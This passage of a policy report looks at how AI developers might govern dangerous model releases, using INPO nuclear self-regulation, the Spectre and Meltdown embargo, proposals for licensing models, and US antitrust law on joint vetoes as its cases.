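The American nuclear power industry has built a voluntary body with real power over its members. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

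INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches the operators at work for a week or two, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly must face the others, who know that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

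Operators faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership for cover and considered the grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, operators also share the cost if an accident at any plant exceeds its own insurance, so each company has a financial stake in the others' safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind INPO and could shut a plant down.

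The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this last power mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO helped to remove the company's leaders only after this shutdown. It told the owner's board early in 1988 that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left.

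Emergency reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. How much INPO contributed is unclear, because government rules became stricter over the same period. The institute also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had noticed the damage in time.

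AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on everyone, which may explain why their chief executives converged so quickly in September 2026. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so a company lost little by helping a neighbour or closing a plant for repairs. A frontier developer that pauses can lose its lead. INPO also oversaw plants the government had already licensed, and it never had to decide whether a competitor could launch a new product.

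AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's insurance arrangement more easily than its lack of competition. They could agree to share part of the cost of any disaster that a member's model causes, with an independent assessor's grades determining how much each pays. A developer considering a risky release would then face higher costs before anything went wrong, and its rivals would have a financial reason to press for caution. The arrangement would still need a way to keep the riskiest company from leaving. The nuclear industry relied on its insurer and its regulator for this.

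## What the Spectre and Meltdown embargo shows about joint decisions among rivals

Rival computer companies already make some dangerous decisions together without a standing body or a law that requires it. When someone finds a flaw in widely used technology, the firms that can fix it often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date so that those affected can prepare. In 2017, competitors kept two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, secret for seven months.

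### Two flaws that no firm could fix alone

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a fast store of recently used data. An attacker can read those traces by timing how quickly the processor fetches data. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, on most Intel processors of the time. Spectre made other programs leak their secrets, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. New chip designs could not help machines already in use, so operating system makers, browser makers and cloud companies had to change their software as well. Intel (2018) told Congress that it sells mainly components and depends on its customers to get updates to users.

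### How the embargo worked

Jann Horn worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own. Horn (2018) writes that the team reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's rule was to publish after 90 days whether or not a fix existed, so publication was due on 30 August. According to Intel, Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing fixes. Project Zero (2019) counts this among ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

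Google could set the disclosure date without a vote because it had the finding and could publish it, but any other insider could publish it too. The companies also held no vote on whom to tell. Google chose the first three companies, a core group developed the fixes, and Intel then told selected computer makers and cloud providers on condition that they stayed silent until 9 January. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel's early list included two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Alibaba. No single organisation appears to have controlled the whole list.

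The embargo's weak point was Linux, an operating system whose developers work mostly in public. From the end of October, they posted versions of a large change that hid the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and the developers were in an unusual hurry to adopt it. On 26 December, an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's chips because they didn't allow a certain kind of speculative access to protected memory. This explanation strongly hinted at what was wrong with Intel's chips.

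Outsiders worked out the rest from the patches, as bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018) recounts. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January. Google (2018) released the details the next day, six days early, citing press reports and growing speculation.

### Who learned too late

The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) both learned of the flaws from the public announcement. CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate such disclosures, first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon withdrew that advice. Its analyst Will Dormann said earlier notice would have let the centre produce a more accurate document, according to a press feature reposted in Juejin's *是什么使得 Spectre 漏洞被整整隐藏了 7 个月才被爆出*. He also doubted that a disclosure of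 this size could ever have gone smoothly.

Smaller competitors had less chance to prepare than large ones. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws in late December, and those of a related system, OpenBSD, said they had no advance notice. The largest cloud companies had been preparing for months, but DigitalOcean, which was much smaller than Amazon or Google, complained that the embargo had limited its ability to work out how the flaws affected it.

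In late January, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked seven companies to explain the embargo. According to The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*, the lawmakers accepted that early disclosure could help attackers but wanted to know whether the companies had considered everyone else. The companies' answers established when the government teams learned of the flaws. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January. It also argued that risks to industrial control systems were probably low, and that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would not have produced fixes sooner.

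That last argument is incomplete, because an operator who can't write a patch may still need weeks to test one. The chairs of the House committee and its Senate counterpart made this point to CERT/CC later in 2018, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that some State Department staff had fatal computer crashes after installing the updates. A wider group of testers might have caught some of these faults. Still, the secrecy was much easier to justify than the choice of whom to tell, because many fixes were ready when the news broke and Intel knew of no attacks using the flaws before then.

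### Why embargoes leak as they grow

Admitting more people would have made a leak more likely. Suppose each insider has a probability q of leaking the secret in any week, independently of the others. With n insiders over w weeks, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × w).

If q, each insider's chance of leaking in a given week, is 0.1%, the chance of a leak over 31 weeks is 46% with 20 insiders and just over 95% with 100. For a given q, the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of weeks, so 100 people could keep the secret for about six weeks at the same risk as 20 people for 31 weeks.

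Admitting people in stages lowers the chance of a leak. If 20 people know from the start and another 80 join for the last six weeks, the chance is 67%, compared with 95% if all 100 know from the start. Intel did something similar when it withheld information from its customers until the fixes were well advanced.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in 2017. Several hundred people probably knew by December, so either the real leak rate per person was below 0.1% a week or the companies were lucky. The secret also came out through work that insiders had to do in public, which the formula leaves out. Outsiders can also find the same flaw themselves. Several other research teams did so during the embargo and agreed to join it, according to Communications of the ACM. Another team might have sold what it found.

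### One member patches early, another waits a year

An embargo has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, since any insider who thinks the secrecy has gone on long enough can end it for everyone. The embargo on KRACK, a 2017 attack on the encryption that protects Wi-Fi networks, nearly ended this way. Its discoverer, Mathy Vanhoef, told OpenBSD's developers on 15 July and proposed to publish around the end of August. Their leader, Theo de Raadt, objected that holding back a finished fix for a month discouraged volunteers. Vanhoef let them release it quietly, which they did on 30 August. By then CERT/CC had alerted many more companies, and publication had been delayed until October.

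Vanhoef came to regret letting OpenBSD patch on 30 August, because anyone who read the patch could have discovered the attack. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) say in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that OpenBSD will in future hear of flaws closer to the end of an embargo. That seems a little harsh, because OpenBSD had permission and kept roughly to the schedule it had heard first, while the others moved the date. Fichtner (2017) pointed out in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* that 30 August fitted the original deadline. A joint procedure should specify in advance who can extend a deadline and whether the new deadline binds members who accepted the old one.

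Downfall, another flaw in Intel processors, stayed secret for far longer, and it shows that an embargo can hold until its agreed date and still last too long. Moghimi (2023) reported the flaw in August 2022 and published it in *Downfall* in August 2023, when Intel was ready to release a fix. The secret was probably easier to keep than Spectre's because the fix came mainly from one company. But the affected chips had been on sale since 2014, and Moghimi needed only two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys. For almost a year, users had no way to know that they should keep sensitive work off shared machines.

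Deadlines exist largely to prevent this. Before Project Zero adopted them, Google's researchers let companies choose when to publish, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. Project Zero then gave companies 90 days, plus a short grace period if a fix was nearly ready, and companies fixed 97% of reported flaws in time.

### What the rules say now

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recommends in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that companies build relationships before a crisis, use a neutral coordinator where appropriate and prepare for the news to break early. These are sensible answers to the failures of January 2018, but they are voluntary and let the companies involved decide who takes part.

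Linux's developers set more definite rules in *Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the kernel's documentation. The company that reports a hardware flaw should list everyone it has told or plans to tell. The developers can bring in any expert they need. If the expert's employer isn't on the list, the reporting company has five working days to object with a compelling reason, and silence counts as consent. The developers sign no non-disclosure agreements but promise confidentiality. Anyone who breaks the promise loses access to the current case and all future ones.

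The kernel rules also limit the embargo to the minimum time needed to develop, test and prepare fixes, and forbid delays for reasons such as a conference talk. Everyone outside the group receives the fix at the same time. This prevents large customers from buying early access, but it doesn't help a small cloud company that needs time to test the fix.

A published list and a short window for objections would have resolved much of the trouble over who belonged in the Spectre group. Project Zero remains sceptical of wide sharing because, in its experience, it leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The kernel's rules do more to prevent inconsistent decisions than to prevent leaks.

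### AI shortens the secret

In 2026, AI made long embargoes much harder to defend. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI's help that "you must treat it as public", because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. They should still not publish working attack code. For other bugs, the developers will hold back a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

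Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that even when anyone could find a bug, few people have, and that announcing it draws attackers' attention. That is a fair point about any single bug, but it weakens as more people run similar tools over the same code.

Organisations that report flaws have also shortened their deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in August 2026. According to a summary quoted in Rainbolt's *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), most GNOME maintainers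 who fixed a bug in time had already done so within 30 days. CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language, cut its usual delay from 28 days to 14 but lets volunteers ask for more time.

If outsiders have a 1% chance of finding a flaw in any given week, they have a 12% chance of finding it during a 13-week embargo. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, they have a 75% chance over the same 13 weeks and a 34% chance even in a four-week embargo.

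Partial leaks are more dangerous too. Project Zero used to argue that announcing a flaw in a named piece of software, without details, gave attackers nothing useful. But *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. Public patches reveal even more. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a Linux fix that a researcher quietly posted in May 2026 while a closed list of engineers kept its significance secret. An outsider recognised what the change was for and ended the embargo by publishing it. In 2017, the Linux patches for Meltdown were public for about two months before the flaw was revealed. Attackers with current tools would probably need much less time than that to work out the flaw from the patches.

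Some fixes still can't be ready in 30 days. Project Zero allows exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown, and Anthropic will negotiate deadlines for critical infrastructure. Protection against the flaws that are hardest to fix therefore depends most on secrecy, which companies are now less able to maintain.

### What carries over to AI releases

Frontier developers could copy the better membership rules. A group that shares warnings about a dangerous new ability, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do, should keep one list of who knows, publish its criteria for admission and provide a way for outsiders to join if they need to prepare. In 2017, companies with products to sell chose which customers and competitors would get a head start. The equivalent for AI would be the largest developers and their cloud partners learning of a danger months before the hospitals or smaller firms it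 threatens.

A panel voting on a model release can admit outside experts and public officials more freely than an embargo on a processor flaw can, provided that it doesn't circulate attack methods or the model's weights. Attackers can start using the details of a flaw once they leak, whereas leaked news that four developers are reviewing a rival's model doesn't give anyone the weights.

The incentives are also less favourable for developers voting on a release. Intel, AMD and Arm went on selling processors throughout the embargo, and all three wanted the flaws fixed. They only needed to agree on when to disclose them. Developers may disagree about whether a release should ever happen, and a refusal costs the applicant sales that its rivals may pick up. Seven months of cooperation over Spectre is weak evidence that competitors would judge one another's products fairly.

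Most importantly, an embargo delays the publication of a warning only until an agreed date, unless someone extends it. A release veto withholds a product and may never end, because refusal is the default under a cautious voting rule. The harm from a mistaken veto therefore continues until the group reconsiders, whereas the harm from a mistaken embargo normally stops growing on the agreed date.

The closest AI equivalent of an embargo is a restricted release with a set date for wider release, like the two-month head start that selected defenders had with Claude Mythos Preview. Developers could agree on a common head start more easily than on a veto, because each would know when it could sell its model. But a head start works only for dangers that defenders can fix in that time. They can repair software before a hacking model becomes widely available, but two months is not long enough to prepare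 for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

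## Giving the decision to one public licensing authority

The arrangements developers have made among themselves leave each company free to go ahead. Licensing by a single public authority requires every developer to get permission first. The most optimistic developer then no longer decides for everybody, which removes the unilateralist's curse, but the authority can still be wrong.

### One decider, five sources of evidence

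If an authority is as accurate as one of the five developers in the running example and sees only its own evidence, it permits an action worth −1 in 16% of cases and refuses one worth +1 equally often. It approves harmful actions far less often than the developers do when they decide alone (58%), but it makes both mistakes more often than a majority vote among them (about 3% each).

An authority that sees all five developers' estimates can average them, which cuts both errors to 1.3% if the developers' errors are independent. It can also adjust for how bad each mistake is. If half of all applications are harmful and a false approval costs C times as much as a false refusal, the authority should approve an action only when its best estimate of the value exceeds

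(v / 2) × ln C,

where v is the variance of the error in that estimate. With five independent estimates, v is 0.2, so at a cost ratio of 20 the threshold is 0.3. The authority then permits 0.2% of harmful actions and refuses 6% of good ones. A vote that needs four approvals out of five permits 0.3% and refuses 18%, because it counts only who is in favour and ignores how strongly. With only its own estimate, the authority would need a threshold of 1.5 and would refuse 69% of good actions. The power to demand evidence is therefore about as important as the power to refuse.

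Developers may tell an official with a legal duty of secrecy things they wouldn't tell a rival. But averaging their assessments doesn't remove the errors they share, so the authority also needs its own testers.

### How a licence would work

A licence for publishing a model's weights might go through seven stages.

1. The law defines which developers and actions need a licence.
2. The developer applies, handing over its risk estimate, its test logs and a description of its safeguards. Rivals can send relevant evidence in confidence.
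3. The authority, or a tester it has approved, examines the exact version that the developer wants to release.
4. The authority decides by a fixed date, and for an irreversible action a missed date counts as a refusal.
5. The authority can attach conditions, such as several months of use on the developer's own servers before publication.
6. The applicant can appeal to different people. If only applicants can appeal, the process will correct false refusals but not false approvals, so someone with evidence of danger needs a right of appeal too.
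7. The authority can withdraw the licence if new evidence appears.

The last stage is of little use for published weights, so almost all the protection has to come before the release.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

In an essay accompanying Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and suggested the FAA as the best template for a regulator. He added that AI might soon look more like nuclear material. Aircraft, drugs and reactors all need approval from a US agency, and the applicant has to show that the product is safe.

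| | Aircraft (FAA) | New drugs (Food and Drug Administration) | Reactors (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | About 5 years for the Boeing 737 MAX | 7–8 years, mostly clinical trials | About 4 years for the Vogtle licence in Georgia |
| False approvals | 737 MAX: 346 deaths in two crashes | 3 of 222 drugs withdrawn | Three Mile Island: partial meltdown, no proven deaths |
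| Refusals and delays | Rarely measured | 71 of 151 drugs refused at first won approval later | No new construction approvals from 1978 to 2012 |

The drug figures are the closest thing to measured error rates. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a safety problem that led to a serious new warning, a safety notice or, in three cases, withdrawal. FDA researchers examined 302 applications from 2000 to 2012. The agency turned down half at first and later approved 71 of those, after a median delay of 14 months. Not all 71 refusals were mistakes, since some companies came back with better evidence.

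The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an authority can fail while following its procedure. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, in October 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

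Reactor licensing shows the opposite danger. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million developing its design and preparing it for certification. Weak demand for electricity and other factors also contributed to the long gap in new construction, so nobody can say how much of it was the regulator's fault. But each plant that the rules prevented probably led to more burning of coal and gas, and more deaths from air pollution.

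An AI authority would have a harder job than any of these agencies. Engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, but there is no agreed test for loss of control. A drug trial measures a fixed compound, while a five-year review of an AI model would outlast several generations of models. Even the withdrawal rate for drugs, a little over 1%, is tolerable partly because pharmacies can stop selling them.

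### What existing law can stop

By late 2026, only China's filing rules openly required government approval before a company could offer a new model to the public.

| Rules | Can they stop a release beforehand? | Can they act afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, officially | No |
| US export controls | Possibly, but the legal basis is disputed | Yes, as in June 2026 |
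| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | Mainly penalties |
| EU AI Act | No general approval requirement | Yes, including recall |
| Chinese filing rules | Yes, for public services in China | Yes |

The American order is a reduced version of a draft that, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, but it doesn't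 stop Congress from creating a licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need the order's benchmark for dangerous models.

Ten days later, the government required a licence by another route. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department had never treated remote access to a model as an export. A customer sued to overturn the order. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated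 export controls*.

Informal pressure also limited a release in advance. Stratfor reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, and said it did not think this should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. The administration completed its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), which makes it hard for developers to tell whether they meet the standard.

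Export controls probably couldn't stop a company from publishing weights, because the rules generally exclude technology that is freely available to the public. The state laws require disclosure and incident reports, but they don't require companies to get permission to publish. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a later amendment removed it.

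The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

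Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, which in practice means waiting for approval before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test their models on at least 2,000 questions, mostly about forbidden content. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These limits mainly address censorship and ordinary consumer harms, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

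### What the proposals would add

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to assess the risks of biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, used an unsuitable evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or had models that an assessment found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

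Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The detailed version is still weaker than a licence, because the agency would mostly respond to models "as deployed". A company in good standing could apparently publish dangerous weights before the agency had grounds to stop it. Amodei's essay describes a stricter system, in which the government blocks a model's release unless it passes its tests.

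His November essay went further. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises it, the five principles are:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory testing by the government or testers it licenses, with power to block training and internal use as well as releases
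- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, possibly through a waiting period
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The power over internal use is the most important addition, because a licence for releases alone would not cover a company that used a dangerous model to build its successor. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

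In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published an outline that called for an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not by itself make a bad test result a reason to refuse deployment, but it would require the department to propose a permanent system, which could include licensing.

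OpenAI's June blueprint would also require testing by CAISI before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its testing deadline. The requirement would therefore mean little if CAISI were short of staff. Khan also warns that the blueprint would override state laws, perhaps years before the federal testing methods meant to replace them exist.

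The November elections improved the chances of a federal AI law, but probably not enough for a licensing requirement to pass. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader told the Associated Press that AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a law would then need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate.

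### Protection for the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an authority comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking this. In August 2026 he said that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. AEI similarly argues that licensing could become a barrier that protects today's leading companies.

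Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepts that large chains find compliance easier. An exemption doesn't help a company that has just outgrown it. If a licence costs $20 million a year in staff and testing, that is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but only 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Fees that rise with revenue could pay for the testing and remove much of this difference.

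Until 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline. It received 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Congress then phased out these controls but kept the FAA's safety rules, and many new airlines started flying. An AI authority should therefore have the power to judge only whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs it. This limit would not prevent subtler capture, because the authority would still rely on developers for expertise, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

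### Expertise and speed

Sacks also predicts long queues. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and a review takes one team six weeks. Two teams could finish about 17 of the 20 reviews each year, so the backlog would grow by about three models a year. A third team would prevent this and would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

Skill is harder to buy than capacity. Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks the developers' talent, methods and access to models. She suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, because there are only about five frontier developers. The authority would probably have to pay salaries well above the normal civil service scale.

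Deadlines help applicants but can lead to worse decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees in return for faster reviews, and by 2001 the median approval time for standard drugs had roughly halved. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA analysts disputed the finding. If it is right, an authority with a fixed deadline needs to be able to refuse unfinished applications without treating each refusal as its own failure.

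### Political misuse

An official who can block a release can also demand favours for allowing it. The James Madison Institute warns that a government could begin by asking for safety evidence and end by controlling what models may output, which it says happened in China.

The June order against Anthropic makes this fear more credible. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company.

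But this happened without a licensing law, so refusing to create one evidently doesn't keep the government from blocking models. It also leaves companies with fewer rules to invoke when the government does. Anthropic's framework suggests limiting the agency to listed violations, making it seek remedies through a court, and requiring it to treat equally capable models equally. In an emergency, an order could take effect at once but would lapse unless a court upheld it.

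These safeguards would make favouritism harder to hide, but a licensing system would still give every future administration permanent access to a power that administrations now have to improvise. An independent commission would offer less protection if the president could remove its members at will. The authority should have to publish its reasons, omitting only attack methods and trade secrets, so that outsiders can compare its decisions.

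### Open-weight developers

A fair authority would refuse open-weight releases more often than access through a company's servers, which would disadvantage companies whose business depends on releasing weights openly. Sacks objects that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Amodei told his critics he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models.

The authority could reduce the damage by automatically approving any model whose dangerous abilities don't exceed those of models that are already public. Exempting small companies is riskier here than elsewhere. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $500 million on research could publish weights of any capability without being covered. More companies will be able to do this as the cost of training falls, so a law on open weights should eventually cover dangerous capability whatever the developer's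 size.

### Developers beyond the authority's reach

Sacks also objects that China will not accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that some Chinese AI rules are already stricter than American ones. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres and stronger protection against theft. These measures could preserve some of the American lead, but they can't make a foreign developer apply for a licence.

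Licensing reduces the risk even if it doesn't cover every developer. Suppose a licence covers four of the five developers, and the authority averages those four companies' estimates. The authority permits an action worth −1 in 2.3% of cases, and the unlicensed developer takes it in 16%. The chance of at least one of these mistakes is 18%, compared with 58% when all five developers decide alone. If the unlicensed developer overrates the action by half a unit, the chance rises to 32%.

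Several national authorities can also recreate the unilateralist's curse. If five authorities each wrongly permit the action 1.3% of the time, with independent errors, and a developer needs only one approval to publish weights that anyone in the world can download, the chance of a false approval is 6%. Requiring all five approvals would create a 6% chance of a false refusal if each authority wrongly refuses just as often. The authorities would do better to pool their evidence and agree that no developer under their control may publish weights until a majority approves.

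## How antitrust law treats a joint veto on releases

Unlike a public authority, rival developers who agree to refuse a release may break antitrust law, because companies that compete for the same customers would be jointly keeping a product off the market. The main rule in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

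The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that an agreed six-month delay cost them 5% of what they paid over those six months. Their loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million, plus legal fees. Each member of the agreement is liable for the whole sum, and a member that pays it can't make the others contribute. A developer that joined the procedure and then lost a vote might also sue, since taking part in an agreement doesn't always prevent a company from claiming damages over it.

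### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers only joint conduct, so a developer that delays its own model doesn't violate it, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had all stayed out. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so. Plaintiffs must allege facts beyond similar behaviour that make an agreement plausible.

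But an agreement need not be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another, but the Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part anyway. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled similarly against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Several toy makers had agreed only on condition that their competitors did too, and the court treated the separate deals as one agreement among them.

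Frontier developers have made conditional offers to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That statement is not an agreement by itself, but a court could infer one if rivals made matching statements and all of them then paused. Judges look for conduct that would hurt a company unless its competitors joined in, and the usual argument for a coordinated pause is that a developer pausing alone would lose its lead.

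Giving the decision to an industry body doesn't avoid the antitrust problem. The 32 teams of the National Football League licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, and in *American Needle* (2010) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the company's licensing decisions were joint conduct by separate businesses. Votes in a standards authority that competing developers control would probably also count as joint conduct.

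### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Almost every contract restrains trade, so courts since 1911 have read the Sherman Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal without considering the reasons for it. This rule covers agreements that almost always harm buyers, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition in three steps.

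1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. If so, the defendants must show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits.

The choice between the two rules often decides the case. In 2009, law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 decisions under the rule of reason and found that 97% ended at the first step because the plaintiff failed to show enough harm. Developers with a joint veto couldn't count on winning at that step, because a plaintiff would have little trouble showing harm if the group included most frontier developers and kept a finished model from customers.

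A court might condemn a joint veto without applying the rule of reason. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a coordinated pause is in form a limit on output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because a league can't exist unless its competing teams agree on some things. It still struck down the limit. Felstead adds that courts may also decline to use the per se rule on unfamiliar kinds of arrangement, and no court has yet judged a veto over AI releases.

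Courts are also more lenient towards a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. Developers with a shared testing laboratory could argue that their veto is part of the project. This argument is not very persuasive, because the laboratory can test models without giving anyone the power to block their release.

### Boycotts

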